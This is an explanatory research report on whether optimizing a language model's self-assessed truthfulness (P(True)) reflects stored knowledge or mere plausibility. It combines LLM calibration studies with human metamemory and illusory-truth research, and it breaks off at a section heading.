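# Does Optimizing a Model's Self-Assessed Truthfulness Track What It Knows or What Sounds Plausible?

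## The question and its terms

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing from those probabilities. If it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true, the probability it assigns to "true" can be used as a score. This score is a self-rating, which some papers call self-judgement or self-evaluation. Self-ratings are inexpensive and need no human labels, so several research groups have tried to make models more truthful by optimizing for higher self-ratings. Whether this can work depends on whether the score reflects information the model holds about the right answer or only features that make an answer look right.

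In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, far above any other answer. When asked whether "BMW" was correct, it gave "yes" a probability of 0.941.

Now suppose someone optimizes for a stronger yes. Two of the candidate answers score higher than "BMW": "Volvo Buses", which is right, and "BMW Group", which is wrong. Both score 0.980, so the score gives no reason to prefer the right one. Plain "Volvo", which also counts as correct, scores only 0.926, so changing the answer from "BMW" to "Volvo" would lower the score. This example shows what can go wrong, but a single question can't show how often it happens.

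The score in this example is P(True), which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced. Their prompt shows the question and a proposed answer, then asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. For a model $M$, a question $q$ and an answer $a$,

$$P(\text{True}) = P_M(\text{"True"} \mid q, a).$$

In practice researchers often compare just the two options. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to the letters A and B, then

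$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}},$$

which is how Gekhman and colleagues computed it. The method has lasted: *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) describes it as still a popular baseline.

The answer $a$ is an input to this formula, so one can compute P(True) for an answer the model never wrote. As Kadavath and colleagues point out, a model normally cannot distinguish its own tokens from someone else's. In self-rating, the model therefore rates a claim about the world, and "self" means only that the same model also wrote the answer.

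An optimizer can change two things, the answer $a$ and the model $M$. Picking the best-rated of several samples changes only the answer. Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes, and training changes its weights. For example, *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used P(True) to choose which answers to train a model to prefer. If the changed model also does the rating, the score can rise because the answers improved or because the model now gives the same answers higher ratings.

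### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A model may hold the right answer but output a different one. This report calls this unspoken knowledge. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington State while still assigning a high probability to Olympia. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) looked for such errors systematically. They had each model answer a question six times, and counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and as unknown if none were. When they then changed the prompt, the models answered between 4% and 24% of the known questions incorrectly, in some cases after quite innocent changes. Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox under a prompt that asked for factual,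 precise answers.

A model may instead be ignorant, meaning it has no usable information about the answer. The difference affects how easily errors can be fixed. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text, they fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and the setting, but at most 3.2% on unknown questions.

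The remaining possibility is a false belief, in which the model consistently favours a particular wrong answer. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counted an error as a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeded its average confidence in correct answers. Across five models, between 35% and 78% of errors on a trivia test met that standard when confidence was measured by P(True). The share depends a good deal on the scale of the scores, falling to between 19% and 36% when ranks replace raw scores, but even that is not small. When asked to reconsider, the models mostly reaffirmed these answers.

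Raising the self-rating could do something different in each case:

- With unspoken knowledge, it could bring the stored answer out, provided the rating draws on the stored information. This is the hope behind the whole approach.
- With ignorance, there is nothing to bring out. The honest result would be a low rating for every candidate, or an admission of not knowing. Pressure towards "yes" works against the low rating, and favours whichever candidate looks best.
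- With a false belief, it would entrench the error. If the model happened to be giving the right answer, it could even replace that answer with the wrong one.

When a large model answers a question about an encyclopedic fact wrongly, the fact is often not missing from the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts when given the original text leading up to them, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them in response to questions. The standard for recall was strict, though, because a model had to answer four questions correctly, including two that reversed the fact (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club when the source names the band first).

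Rephrasing a question is a rough way to test whether a model knows the answer without looking inside the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear under some equivalent phrasing from errors that persist under every phrasing. The first kind suggests that the model knew the answer but didn't give it. The second could come from ignorance or a false belief, which the test can't distinguish.

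### Knowledge as ranking

The answer depends on what "know" means, and philosophers disagree about that. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) translates five standard definitions into conditions on language models. One requires a true belief that fits with everything else the model believes, so a model that gets a fact right but contradicts it elsewhere does not know it. Another also requires a justification. A third requires that the belief arise from aiming at the truth, which seems hard to check in a neural network.

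Gekhman and colleagues use a definition that a computer can apply. Collect correct answers $a$ and plausible wrong answers $\tilde a$ to a question, score them all with some scoring method $S$, and count how often a correct answer beats a wrong one:

$$K_q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of such pairs. Full knowledge of the answer means $K_q = 1$. The model need not ever say the answer. The price is that the definition ignores related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge: a model could rank Paris first as the capital of France and still be confused about whether Paris is in France.

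Knowledge in this sense depends on the scoring method. The Volvo question had two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight correct-wrong pairs. Scoring by the probability of writing each answer ranks three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five correctly, and a probe ranks all eight correctly.

A probe needs some explanation. As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations (also called hidden states). A probe is a small classifier that reads one such list, $h$, and estimates a property of the text, here whether an answer is correct. In the simplest version it learns one weight per number and outputs

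$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The model itself stays as it was. But the weights $w$ come from examples that somebody has labelled right or wrong, so a probe, unlike P(True), gets outside help with what to look for.

The choice of training examples can affect what the probe learns. Gekhman and colleagues used questions that the model answered correctly by default, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the same model had produced at a high-randomness setting. If the wrong answers were invented instead, the model would often assign them low probability, and the probe might learn to detect likelihood. If the examples were whatever answers the model happened to give, the right ones would come mostly from questions it knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, so the probe might learn to recognize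 familiar questions. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether either problem would occur in their setup.

If a probe ranks answers better than any score based on the model's output probabilities, the difference is hidden knowledge. In the Volvo case, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, although the model never wrote that name in 1,000 samples.

Models usually endorse their correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe trained on correctness might be detecting endorsement instead. Conflict cases, where the model rejects a correct answer or endorses a wrong one, separate the two. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, gives the example of a model that computes 14 × 14 as 197 (it is 196) and then gives a probability of 0.86 that this is correct. Lu takes the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model receives any request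 for a rating, so the wording of that request cannot influence them.

### Four meanings of plausibility

A model's self-assessment may instead track plausibility, meaning any feature that makes a claim seem true whether or not it is. Papers use the word for at least four different things, and an experiment that controls for one may not control for the others.

One way an answer can sound plausible is through likely wording. "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct answers to the bus question, yet Gemma gave the first a probability of 0.012 and the second almost none, perhaps because "Volvo" already appears in the question. A self-rating that followed token probability would be higher for the more likely wording, whether or not the answer was correct.

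A subject's popularity is a clue to whether a model's answer about it will be right. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages in their sample. Of the facts that Gemini 3 Pro had stored, it recalled 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed. But popularity doesn't help in choosing between two answers about the same obscure subject.

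Agreement among samples means that the model gives the same answer each time it is sampled, or most of the time. With a probability of 0.761, "BMW" would appear in about three of every four samples and win a majority vote. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such repeated errors stay as frequent, or become more frequent, as models grow, while inconsistent errors become rarer. Agreement is closely related to likely wording, but it counts different wordings of an answer together, so an answer can be common among samples even when no single phrasing of it is likely.

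Finally, there is common belief, which is found across the world's texts and not just in one model's tendencies. Many people will say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a model trained on what people write may produce the same claim. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The largest models of that time were generally the least truthful. Common belief is an obvious source of false beliefs in the sense above, and checking one model against another is weak protection if both were trained on the same texts.

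### Calibration, AUC and rival answers

Calibration is one of the two measures that dominate the literature on confidence. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of correct answers. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard illustration that answers with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Formally, $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rating} = p) = p$ for every $p$.

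AUC (area under the curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Halving every rating would ruin calibration but leave AUC unchanged.

Better calibration can even come with worse ranking. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with a value for its bin gave the best calibration but made the ranking worse. The worse ranking makes sense, since answers in the same bin end up tied.

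Neither measure shows whether a model can choose between rival answers. Suppose a model rates ten answers to an easy question at 0.9 each, and nine are right. It rates ten answers to a hard question at 0.1 each, and one is right. Its calibration is perfect, because 90% of the answers rated 0.9 are right and 10% of those rated 0.1 are right, but its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either question.

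For AUC, there are ten right and ten wrong answers in total, so 100 pairs. In 81 of them the right answer comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question, and the right answer wins. In 18 both answers come from the same question, and they tie. In the one pair left, the right answer to the hard question loses to the wrong answer to the easy one. So

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{81 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 18}{100} = 0.90.$$

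That would be an impressive result in most papers on model confidence, but the ratings cannot pick out the right answer to either question, because all answers to the same question get the same rating. AUC computed separately for each question is therefore 0.5. The ratings only distinguish the easy question from the hard one.

The example follows a thought experiment in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* by Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), who also ran into the problem in practice. They sampled several solutions to a problem and took a vote, weighting each solution by the model's confidence in it. With equal weights, this is an ordinary majority vote. They tried four ways of getting a confidence score. Asking the model for just a 0 or 1 gave the best calibrated scores but helped the vote least. P(True) helped most because it ranked rival answers better, even though it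 was less well calibrated.

Optimizing a self-rating also requires that the rating rank answers well within a single question. Someone who picks the best of several samples, or trains a model to prefer one answer over another, compares answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty stays fixed. A high AUC over a mixed set of questions is poor evidence of within-question ranking, because it can come from separating easy questions from hard ones.

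In longer writing, such as a biography, the model chooses which claims to make, so a rating that only separated easy claims from hard ones could still improve accuracy by favouring texts that keep to well-known facts. The biography would contain fewer errors without revealing any knowledge the model had previously left unexpressed.

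## Human experiments on confidence and ease of recall

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied what people base their confidence in their own answers on. A person who feels sure of an answer may be detecting the fact in memory, or may be responding to something that usually accompanies knowledge, such as how quickly the answer came to mind. Experimenters can separate the two by making an answer easier to think of without making it truer.

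### Monitoring and control

The study of how people monitor and control their own memory is called metamemory. Nelson and Narens (1990) proposed a widely adopted framework for it in *Metamemory*. They split the mind into an object level, which does the learning and remembering, and a meta-level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. A student is monitoring when she judges that she has learned a French word, and exercising control if she then stops studying it.

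Monitoring takes several forms. A feeling of knowing is the sense that one would recognize an answer one can't recall. A judgement of learning predicts whether one will remember something later. Confidence concerns an answer already given, so it is the closest human counterpart to a model's self-rating. Nelson and Narens note that people's judgements about future performance don't correlate highly even with each other, so a result about one kind of judgement may not hold for another. Several of the best-known experiments on ease of recall measured predictions about later memory rather than confidence.

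Poor monitoring leads to poor control. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get everything right. They then recalled 49% of the items.

Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. An astronomer might assume that the telescope gives a perfect view, while a specialist in optics would study the instrument itself for distortions. They recommend studying people's reports about their own minds as the specialist would study the telescope. But they add that a system can use its own reports to change its behaviour even when those reports are distorted. Optimizing a language model's self-rating works the same way. The rating is the monitoring and steering or training is the control, so any systematic error in the rating affects what the model says.

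### Direct access or inference

Hart (1965) asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, he asked whether they felt they knew the answer, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. They recognized the right answer more often when they had felt they knew it. Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that can check whether an item is in memory even when they can't retrieve it. This is called the direct-access account. Applied to confidence, it implies that people feel surer the stronger the memory is.

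In a test of memory for pictures, Chandler (1994) found that studying other, related pictures made people worse at recognizing the ones they had to remember, yet more confident in their choices. This suggests that confidence doesn't depend only on memory strength, because if it did, anything that made people less accurate should also make them less confident.

The main alternative is that people infer how much they know from cues. Koriat's accessibility account applies this to the feeling of knowing. Someone who can't recall a name may still think of its first letter or of a similar name. According to Koriat, the feeling of knowing grows as more of these cues come to mind and as they come more easily, whether or not they are correct. The feeling is usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is correct.

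Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this by finding questions for which most of what comes to mind is wrong. He sorted general-knowledge questions by whether the people who offered an answer were mostly right or mostly wrong. Among people who offered no answer, a stronger feeling of knowing went with better recognition of the right answer later when others' answers were mostly right (an average correlation of 0.31), but with worse recognition when they were mostly wrong (−0.18).

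The reversal also appeared for questions that drew a variety of wrong answers from different people, which misleading clues would explain. A defender of direct access could argue that people had stored a wrong answer to the second kind of question and that the monitor had correctly detected it, which would make these cases false beliefs. But where the wrong answers varied, it is hard to see what single stored answer the monitor could have been detecting.

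Researchers who think people infer their confidence from cues distinguish between the content of what a person retrieves, such as reasons for and against an answer, and the experience of retrieving it, including speed and effort. These two kinds of cue can conflict. Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008) asked people to list reasons supporting their answers, and those who had to list four were less confident than those who had to list one. Four reasons provide more support than one but are harder to find, and the difficulty apparently affected confidence more than the extra support did.

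### Ease without accuracy

Experimenters have made several things easier to process, including the question, the answer and the print. Reder and Ritter (1992) made the question more familiar. They showed people arithmetic problems and gave them less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. Some problems came up repeatedly, so people learned the answers. The experimenters then changed the operation in some of these problems, for example from multiplication to addition, so the numbers were familiar but the answer was new. People still tended to choose recall, and the more often they had seen the numbers, the more likely they were to choose it.

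This is the human version of being misled by a familiar subject, a cue that can't favour one answer to a question over another.

Kelley and Lindsay (1993) made particular answers easier to recall by having people read a list of words before a general-knowledge test. The list included answers to some of the questions. One question asked for Buffalo Bill's last name, which is Cody. Some people had read "Cody", and others had read "Hickok", the name of a different figure of the American West. Reading either name made people give it more often, more quickly and with more confidence. Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to self-ratings, because the cue favoured one answer over its rival on the same question, whether or not that answer was correct.

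In an experiment by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted whether they would later recall each answer without seeing the question again. The faster they had answered, the more likely they thought they were to remember, as Koriat and colleagues also report. In fact, they had better memory for the answers that had taken longer, perhaps because the effort made the occasion more memorable. Speed would have been a reasonable guide to whether they knew the fact, but it misled them about whether they would remember having given the answer.

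In Rhodes and Castel (2008), people studied words printed in 18-point or 48-point type and predicted how well they would remember them. They expected to remember the large words better, but recalled about as many of the small ones. Mueller, Dunlosky and colleagues (2014) found evidence that this expectation came from a belief about memory and had little to do with large print being easier to read, which had been the obvious explanation. They found no reliable difference in how quickly people processed words of the two sizes, and people who were merely told about such an experiment also expected the large words to be more memorable.

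People don't apply all their beliefs about memory when predicting recall. Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, cites an experiment in which people studying word pairs predicted about the same level of recall whether they expected the test immediately, in a week or in a year. Presumably they all knew that people forget things over a year. So the belief explanation may be right for print size but not in general.

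Psychologists have a similar dispute about repeated questioning. People who answer the same question several times without learning whether they are right become more confident but no more accurate. Closer analysis suggests that this happens because they notice they are giving the same answer as before, although psychologists used to attribute it to their answering faster each time. In both disputes, a rating rose without any gain in accuracy, and ease seemed the obvious cause but may not have been. To show that a cue drives confidence, an experimenter has to measure or change that cue separately.

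### Repetition and belief

Repetition also makes statements more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had people rate the truth of statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements were repeated in each session, and the rest were new. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false ones, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." People came to rate the repeated statements, both true and false, as more valid than the new ones.

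Repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer, but the effect is fairly small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for an apparent shortage of published small studies with weak results, it estimates that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. The effect did not differ reliably between true and false statements.

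Repetition's effect on belief depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations when they read it passively, but only 0.10 when they had to judge whether it was true. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. But when people were told that a particular statement was false, repetition made them believe it slightly less on average.

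The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Ye and colleagues also describe a rival explanation, the referential theory, in which repetition strengthens the links between the concepts in a statement, and people judge truth by how well those concepts fit together. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times and attributes the effect to quicker reading, a bias towards answering "true", and a faster build-up of support for the statement.

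Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a statement raised people's belief in it even when it contradicted common knowledge. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only had this effect on statements people knew nothing about. It seems that people could know a fact and still not use it when judging a sentence that contradicted it.

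They then compared two models of how this might happen. Let $K$ be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, $F$ the probability that ease leads them to answer "true", and $G$ the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on. If people consult their knowledge first, the probability of calling a false statement true is

$$(1-K)\,[F + (1-F)\,G].$$

If ease comes first, and people consult their knowledge only when a statement doesn't feel easy, it is

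$$F + (1-F)(1-K)\,G.$$

The models differ most when knowledge is certain. With $K = 1$, the first expression is zero, so repetition has no effect, while the second is $F$, so knowledge does not reduce the damage from repetition. Fazio and colleagues found that the second model fitted their data better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this, partly because $F$ and $G$ appear in the knowledge-first model only in the combination $F + (1-F)G$, so the data can't determine them separately. The original comparison also assumed that people retrieve knowledge equally easily for true and false statements, although "a glider is an airplane without an engine" is probably a better reminder of the fact than the same sentence about a helicopter. Models that allowed for both points did about equally well on seven existing data sets.

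In a new experiment with 198 people, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, in plausible false ones by 0.25 and in obviously implausible ones by 0.17. Of the knowledge-first and ease-first models, only the knowledge-first model fitted these results. In a second experiment, some statements came with a helpful reminder, for instance that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. The knowledge-first model again fitted better, though not well, and the reminders did not shrink the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to protect people against repetition more than Fazio and colleagues concluded, but not completely, since repetition had a small effect even on the implausible statements.

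### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease can look foolish in experiments like these because the experimenters made ease uninformative, either by repeating true and false statements equally often or by planting wrong answers. The psychologist Christian Unkelbach has argued that people encounter true statements more often than false ones outside the laboratory, so true statements should be easier to process on average.

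We would expect this because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Even if people are often mistaken, their mistakes spread over many answers, so any particular mistake comes up less often than the right answer. The exception is a misconception that many people share.

Bayes' rule gives the value of ease as evidence. Let $T$ mean that a statement is true and $E$ that it is easy to process. Then

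$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)}.$$

Suppose that half of all statements are true, and that 60% of the true ones but only 30% of the false ones are easy to process. An easy statement is then twice as likely to be true as false, so someone who believes the easy statements will be right about two-thirds of them. If an experimenter makes the two percentages equal, ease no longer helps anyone tell true statements from false ones. If an advertiser makes false claims easier to process than true ones, an easy claim is more likely to be false.

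Hertwig and colleagues (2008) tested whether ease of recognition predicts quantities such as city populations and musicians' record sales. The name that people recognized faster tended to belong to the larger city or the better-selling musician. People could notice differences in recognition time of about a tenth of a second, and they mostly guessed that the name they recognized faster had the larger population or higher sales.

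People can also learn to distrust statements that are easy to process. Unkelbach (2007) trained people on statements where the easy-to-read ones were false, and the participants later rated repeated statements as less true than new ones. If people learn from experience what ease means, relying on it is reasonable as long as new statements resemble old ones.

Confidence, too, usually predicts accuracy. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found a positive relationship overall, even on a test that deliberately included misleading questions. The relationship can appear even when people seem to have no relevant knowledge. In a 1975 experiment, Koriat gave people pairs of opposites from languages they didn't know and asked them to match each word to its meaning. For example, they had to decide which of "tuun" and "luk" meant "deep" and which meant "shallow". They were right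 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, perhaps because some sounds suggest similar meanings to speakers of different languages. Their accuracy also rose with their confidence, from 54% at the lowest rating to 66% at the highest.

### Confidence follows agreement

Koriat proposed that people's confidence followed how appealing a translation was rather than whether it was right. The right translation was usually also the one that most people found appealing, so people seemed able to tell when they were right, even about a language they had never heard of. In 1976 he repeated the experiment with many word pairs that most people got wrong. On those pairs, people were more confident when they gave the popular, wrong translation than when they gave the right one.

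The 2008 experiment extended this to general knowledge. Forty-one students answered 105 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat sorted the questions into those where a statistically reliable majority chose the right answer, those where such a majority chose the wrong one, and those with no reliable majority. He measured the relationship between confidence and accuracy with gamma, which runs from −1 to 1. Gamma is calculated over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, excluding ties in confidence. It is the share of pairs where the right answer got the higher confidence minus the share where the wrong one did. Without ties, gamma equals $2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$.

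| Most people chose | Questions | Gamma, confidence and accuracy | Gamma, decision time and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the right answer | 35 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| neither answer | 57 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| the wrong answer | 13 | −0.24 | 0.20 |

Ignoring ties, the first and last confidence figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.74 and 0.38. On the 13 questions that most people got wrong, a person therefore tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The students were on average 69% confident and 23% correct on these questions.

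Decision time shows the same reversal. People's right answers were faster than their wrong ones on the first group of questions, but slower on the last. In all three groups they were more confident in their faster answers, so they seem to have treated speed as a sign of being right throughout, and they could not tell from the experience of answering which questions were misleading.

Koriat later developed this into the self-consistency model. When people choose between two answers, they bring to mind a small sample of considerations, which may be facts, images or vague associations, each favouring one answer. They choose the answer with more support, and they are more confident when more of the considerations agree. Different people draw on largely the same pool of considerations, so they tend to favour the same answer.

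Suppose that each consideration favours the majority's answer with probability 0.7, and that a person samples seven. The probability that they choose that answer is

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{7-k} \approx 0.87.$$

The other 13% of the time, the sample happens to favour the minority answer, usually by a narrow margin. Six or seven considerations favour the majority answer in about 33% of samples, and the minority answer in only 0.4%. On average, people who choose the majority answer have 74% of their considerations behind it, compared with 61% for people who choose the minority answer. If $\hat p$ is the share behind the chosen answer, the model takes confidence to follow

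$$1 - \sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)},$$

which rises from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for complete agreement. So people who choose the majority answer should be more confident, and this calculation never uses the information about which answer is true.

The number seven is a guess. People listed about three reasons per question when they had to write them down, and Koriat assumed that many considerations are never put into words. But the main prediction doesn't depend on the exact number, and the 2008 data supported it when he reanalysed them. People who gave the majority answer were 70.9% confident on average, compared with 64.6% for people who gave the minority answer. The majority group was more confident on 78 of the 104 questions where the students disagreed.

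On this account, confidence is a forecast of whether a person would give the same answer again. That would explain overconfidence, because people can consistently give the same wrong answer, and researchers compare confidence with correctness rather than consistency. Koriat (2024) argues more generally that confidence tracks how reliable a choice is, and only indirectly how accurate it is.

One result suggests that confidence may depend on more than consensus. Koriat matched the 13 questions that most people got wrong with 13 that equally large majorities got right. The majority answer received 15.8 percentage points more confidence than the minority answer when the majority was right, but only 4.8 points more when the majority was wrong. If confidence depended only on agreement, the two differences should have been about the same. People may have had some sense of the truth that partly offset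 the influence of the popular answer. But with so few questions, the two sets might have differed in some other way.

The reversal also occurs outside trivia. Koriat (2011) found it in perceptual comparisons, and a review by Koriat and Adiv (2015) describes supporting evidence from a range of tasks. Much of this work comes from Koriat's laboratory, but Brewer and Sampaio (2006) found a similar pattern in memory for sentences. Some of their sentences were likely to produce false memories. For example, after reading that an absent-minded professor didn't have his car keys, people tend to remember that he forgot them. The gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.26 for ordinary sentences and −0.44 for the misleading ones.

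Koriat had to search for misleading questions and test them in advance to get enough, so 13 out of 105 is weak evidence of how often the reversal occurs in ordinary life. It would also be misleading to conclude from people's confidence on ordinary questions that they can detect truth, because a test can distinguish truth from consensus only if it includes questions on which the two disagree.

### Systems without a sense of effort

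Some of these findings depend on time and effort, which don't carry over easily to language models. A model that answers without writing out any reasoning goes through the same layers for every token, whether the question is easy or hard, so slow recall can't serve as a cue. A model that reasons in writing may write more about a hard question, so length could serve as a cue, but length is different from a feeling of difficulty. Researchers often use token probability as a stand-in for fluency, but the human experiments don't show that it affects a model's self-rating the way ease affects a person's confidence. Experiments on models are needed to test whether repetition and familiarity raise their ratings.

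Other explanations don't require feelings. The referential theory of illusory truth requires only stored associations that become stronger and fit together. The belief explanation of the print-size effect could apply to a model that has learned people's ideas about which claims deserve trust. Koriat's self-consistency model requires only sampling and counting, so it resembles measuring agreement among a language model's answers. In both cases, repeated errors produce unwarranted confidence.

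P(True) involves no such sampling. It might still reflect how likely the model is to give an answer, in which case raising it would favour the answers the model already gives most often, much as rewarding agreement with the majority vote would. But the human evidence against direct access doesn't rule it out in models, which compute the rating from internal activations that may also encode the answer. Researchers can also examine those activations, whereas Hart and Koriat had to infer what was in memory from behaviour.

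The argument about when a cue is valid depends only on probabilities, so it applies to any system. Ease and agreement are useful to people because, among answers that normally come up, true ones usually have more of both. An optimizer that searches for the highest self-rating instead picks answers that score unusually well, including any wrong ones with an unusual amount of whatever raises the rating. A self-rating that is a good guide to a model's ordinary answers could therefore be a poor guide to the answers that optimization selects.

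## How well models rate their own answers

The first tests of P(True) used models that had learned only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues tested four such models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Each model had to answer trivia questions, solve maths problems, supply the last word of a passage and write short programs, then rate its own answers. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, and larger models were usually better at judging their own answers than smaller ones.

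The ratings depended on the prompt. Without examples, most were near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples of rated answers mainly improved calibration, with a smaller gain in AUC. The examples seem to have helped the models use the scale more than they helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to rate one of them also improved the ratings, especially for short answers. Kadavath and colleagues describe this as letting the model consider other possibilities, but it also shows the model which answers recur. In their example, which asks for the third US president, "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the five answers and three other names appear once each. The model could rate Jefferson higher because it has stored the fact or because the name is repeated.

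All of these tests pooled answers to many questions, so the AUC measures ranking across questions. Question difficulty alone can produce a high AUC. In the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues trained a second score, P(IK) (for "I know"), which is computed from the question without an answer. It separated trivia questions that the largest model usually got right from those it usually got wrong with an AUC of 0.864.

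### Does asking add anything to likelihood?

A model already assigns a probability to its answer. Asking it whether the answer is true takes an extra pass through the model, which is only worth doing if the reply adds information beyond that probability. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested whether it does on five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

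For an answer option made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, Phalod computed the total log-likelihood and the average per token:

$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(t_j \mid q, t_{<j}), \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{L}.$$

The option with the best average score counted as the model's answer. Converting the scores for all the options into probabilities gave one measure of confidence in that answer, and the model's P(True) rating gave another. The table shows the AUC for each.

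| Model | ARC: average | ARC: total | ARC: P(True) | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: total | TruthfulQA: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

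On the science questions, P(True) clearly beat both likelihood scores for three of the five models. The other two got about 28% of these questions right, which is close to guessing, so they may have had little knowledge to base a rating on. On TruthfulQA, P(True) did worse than total likelihood for every model. This was still true with a second prompt that asked the model to audit the answer, although that prompt raised Qwen 1.5B's AUC from 0.548 to 0.620.

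If Qwen 7B can decline to answer, and at most 10% of the science answers it gives can be wrong, it could answer 46% of the questions using P(True) to decide which to answer, and 33% using total likelihood. On TruthfulQA, with a looser limit of 20% wrong, it could answer fewer than 1% of the questions using P(True) and 35% using total likelihood.

The comparison with total likelihood isn't quite like for like, because total likelihood was also used to choose the answers it ranked, and those answers seem to have been better. Among the 80% of science questions where Qwen 7B was most confident, it got 24% wrong when total likelihood was used for both choosing and ranking answers, but 37% wrong when average likelihood was used for both. P(True) may have done well on science partly by flagging wrong answers that a poor selection rule had picked. That would still be useful information that average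 likelihood didn't provide.

TinyLlama's 0.363 is the most worrying figure in the table because its wrong answers to TruthfulQA tended to get higher ratings than its right ones. Koriat found the same reversal in people on questions that most of them got wrong. If the reversal also held among different answers to the same question, choosing the highest-rated answer would make the model less truthful. But Phalod rated only one answer per question, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it does.

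### What post-training changes

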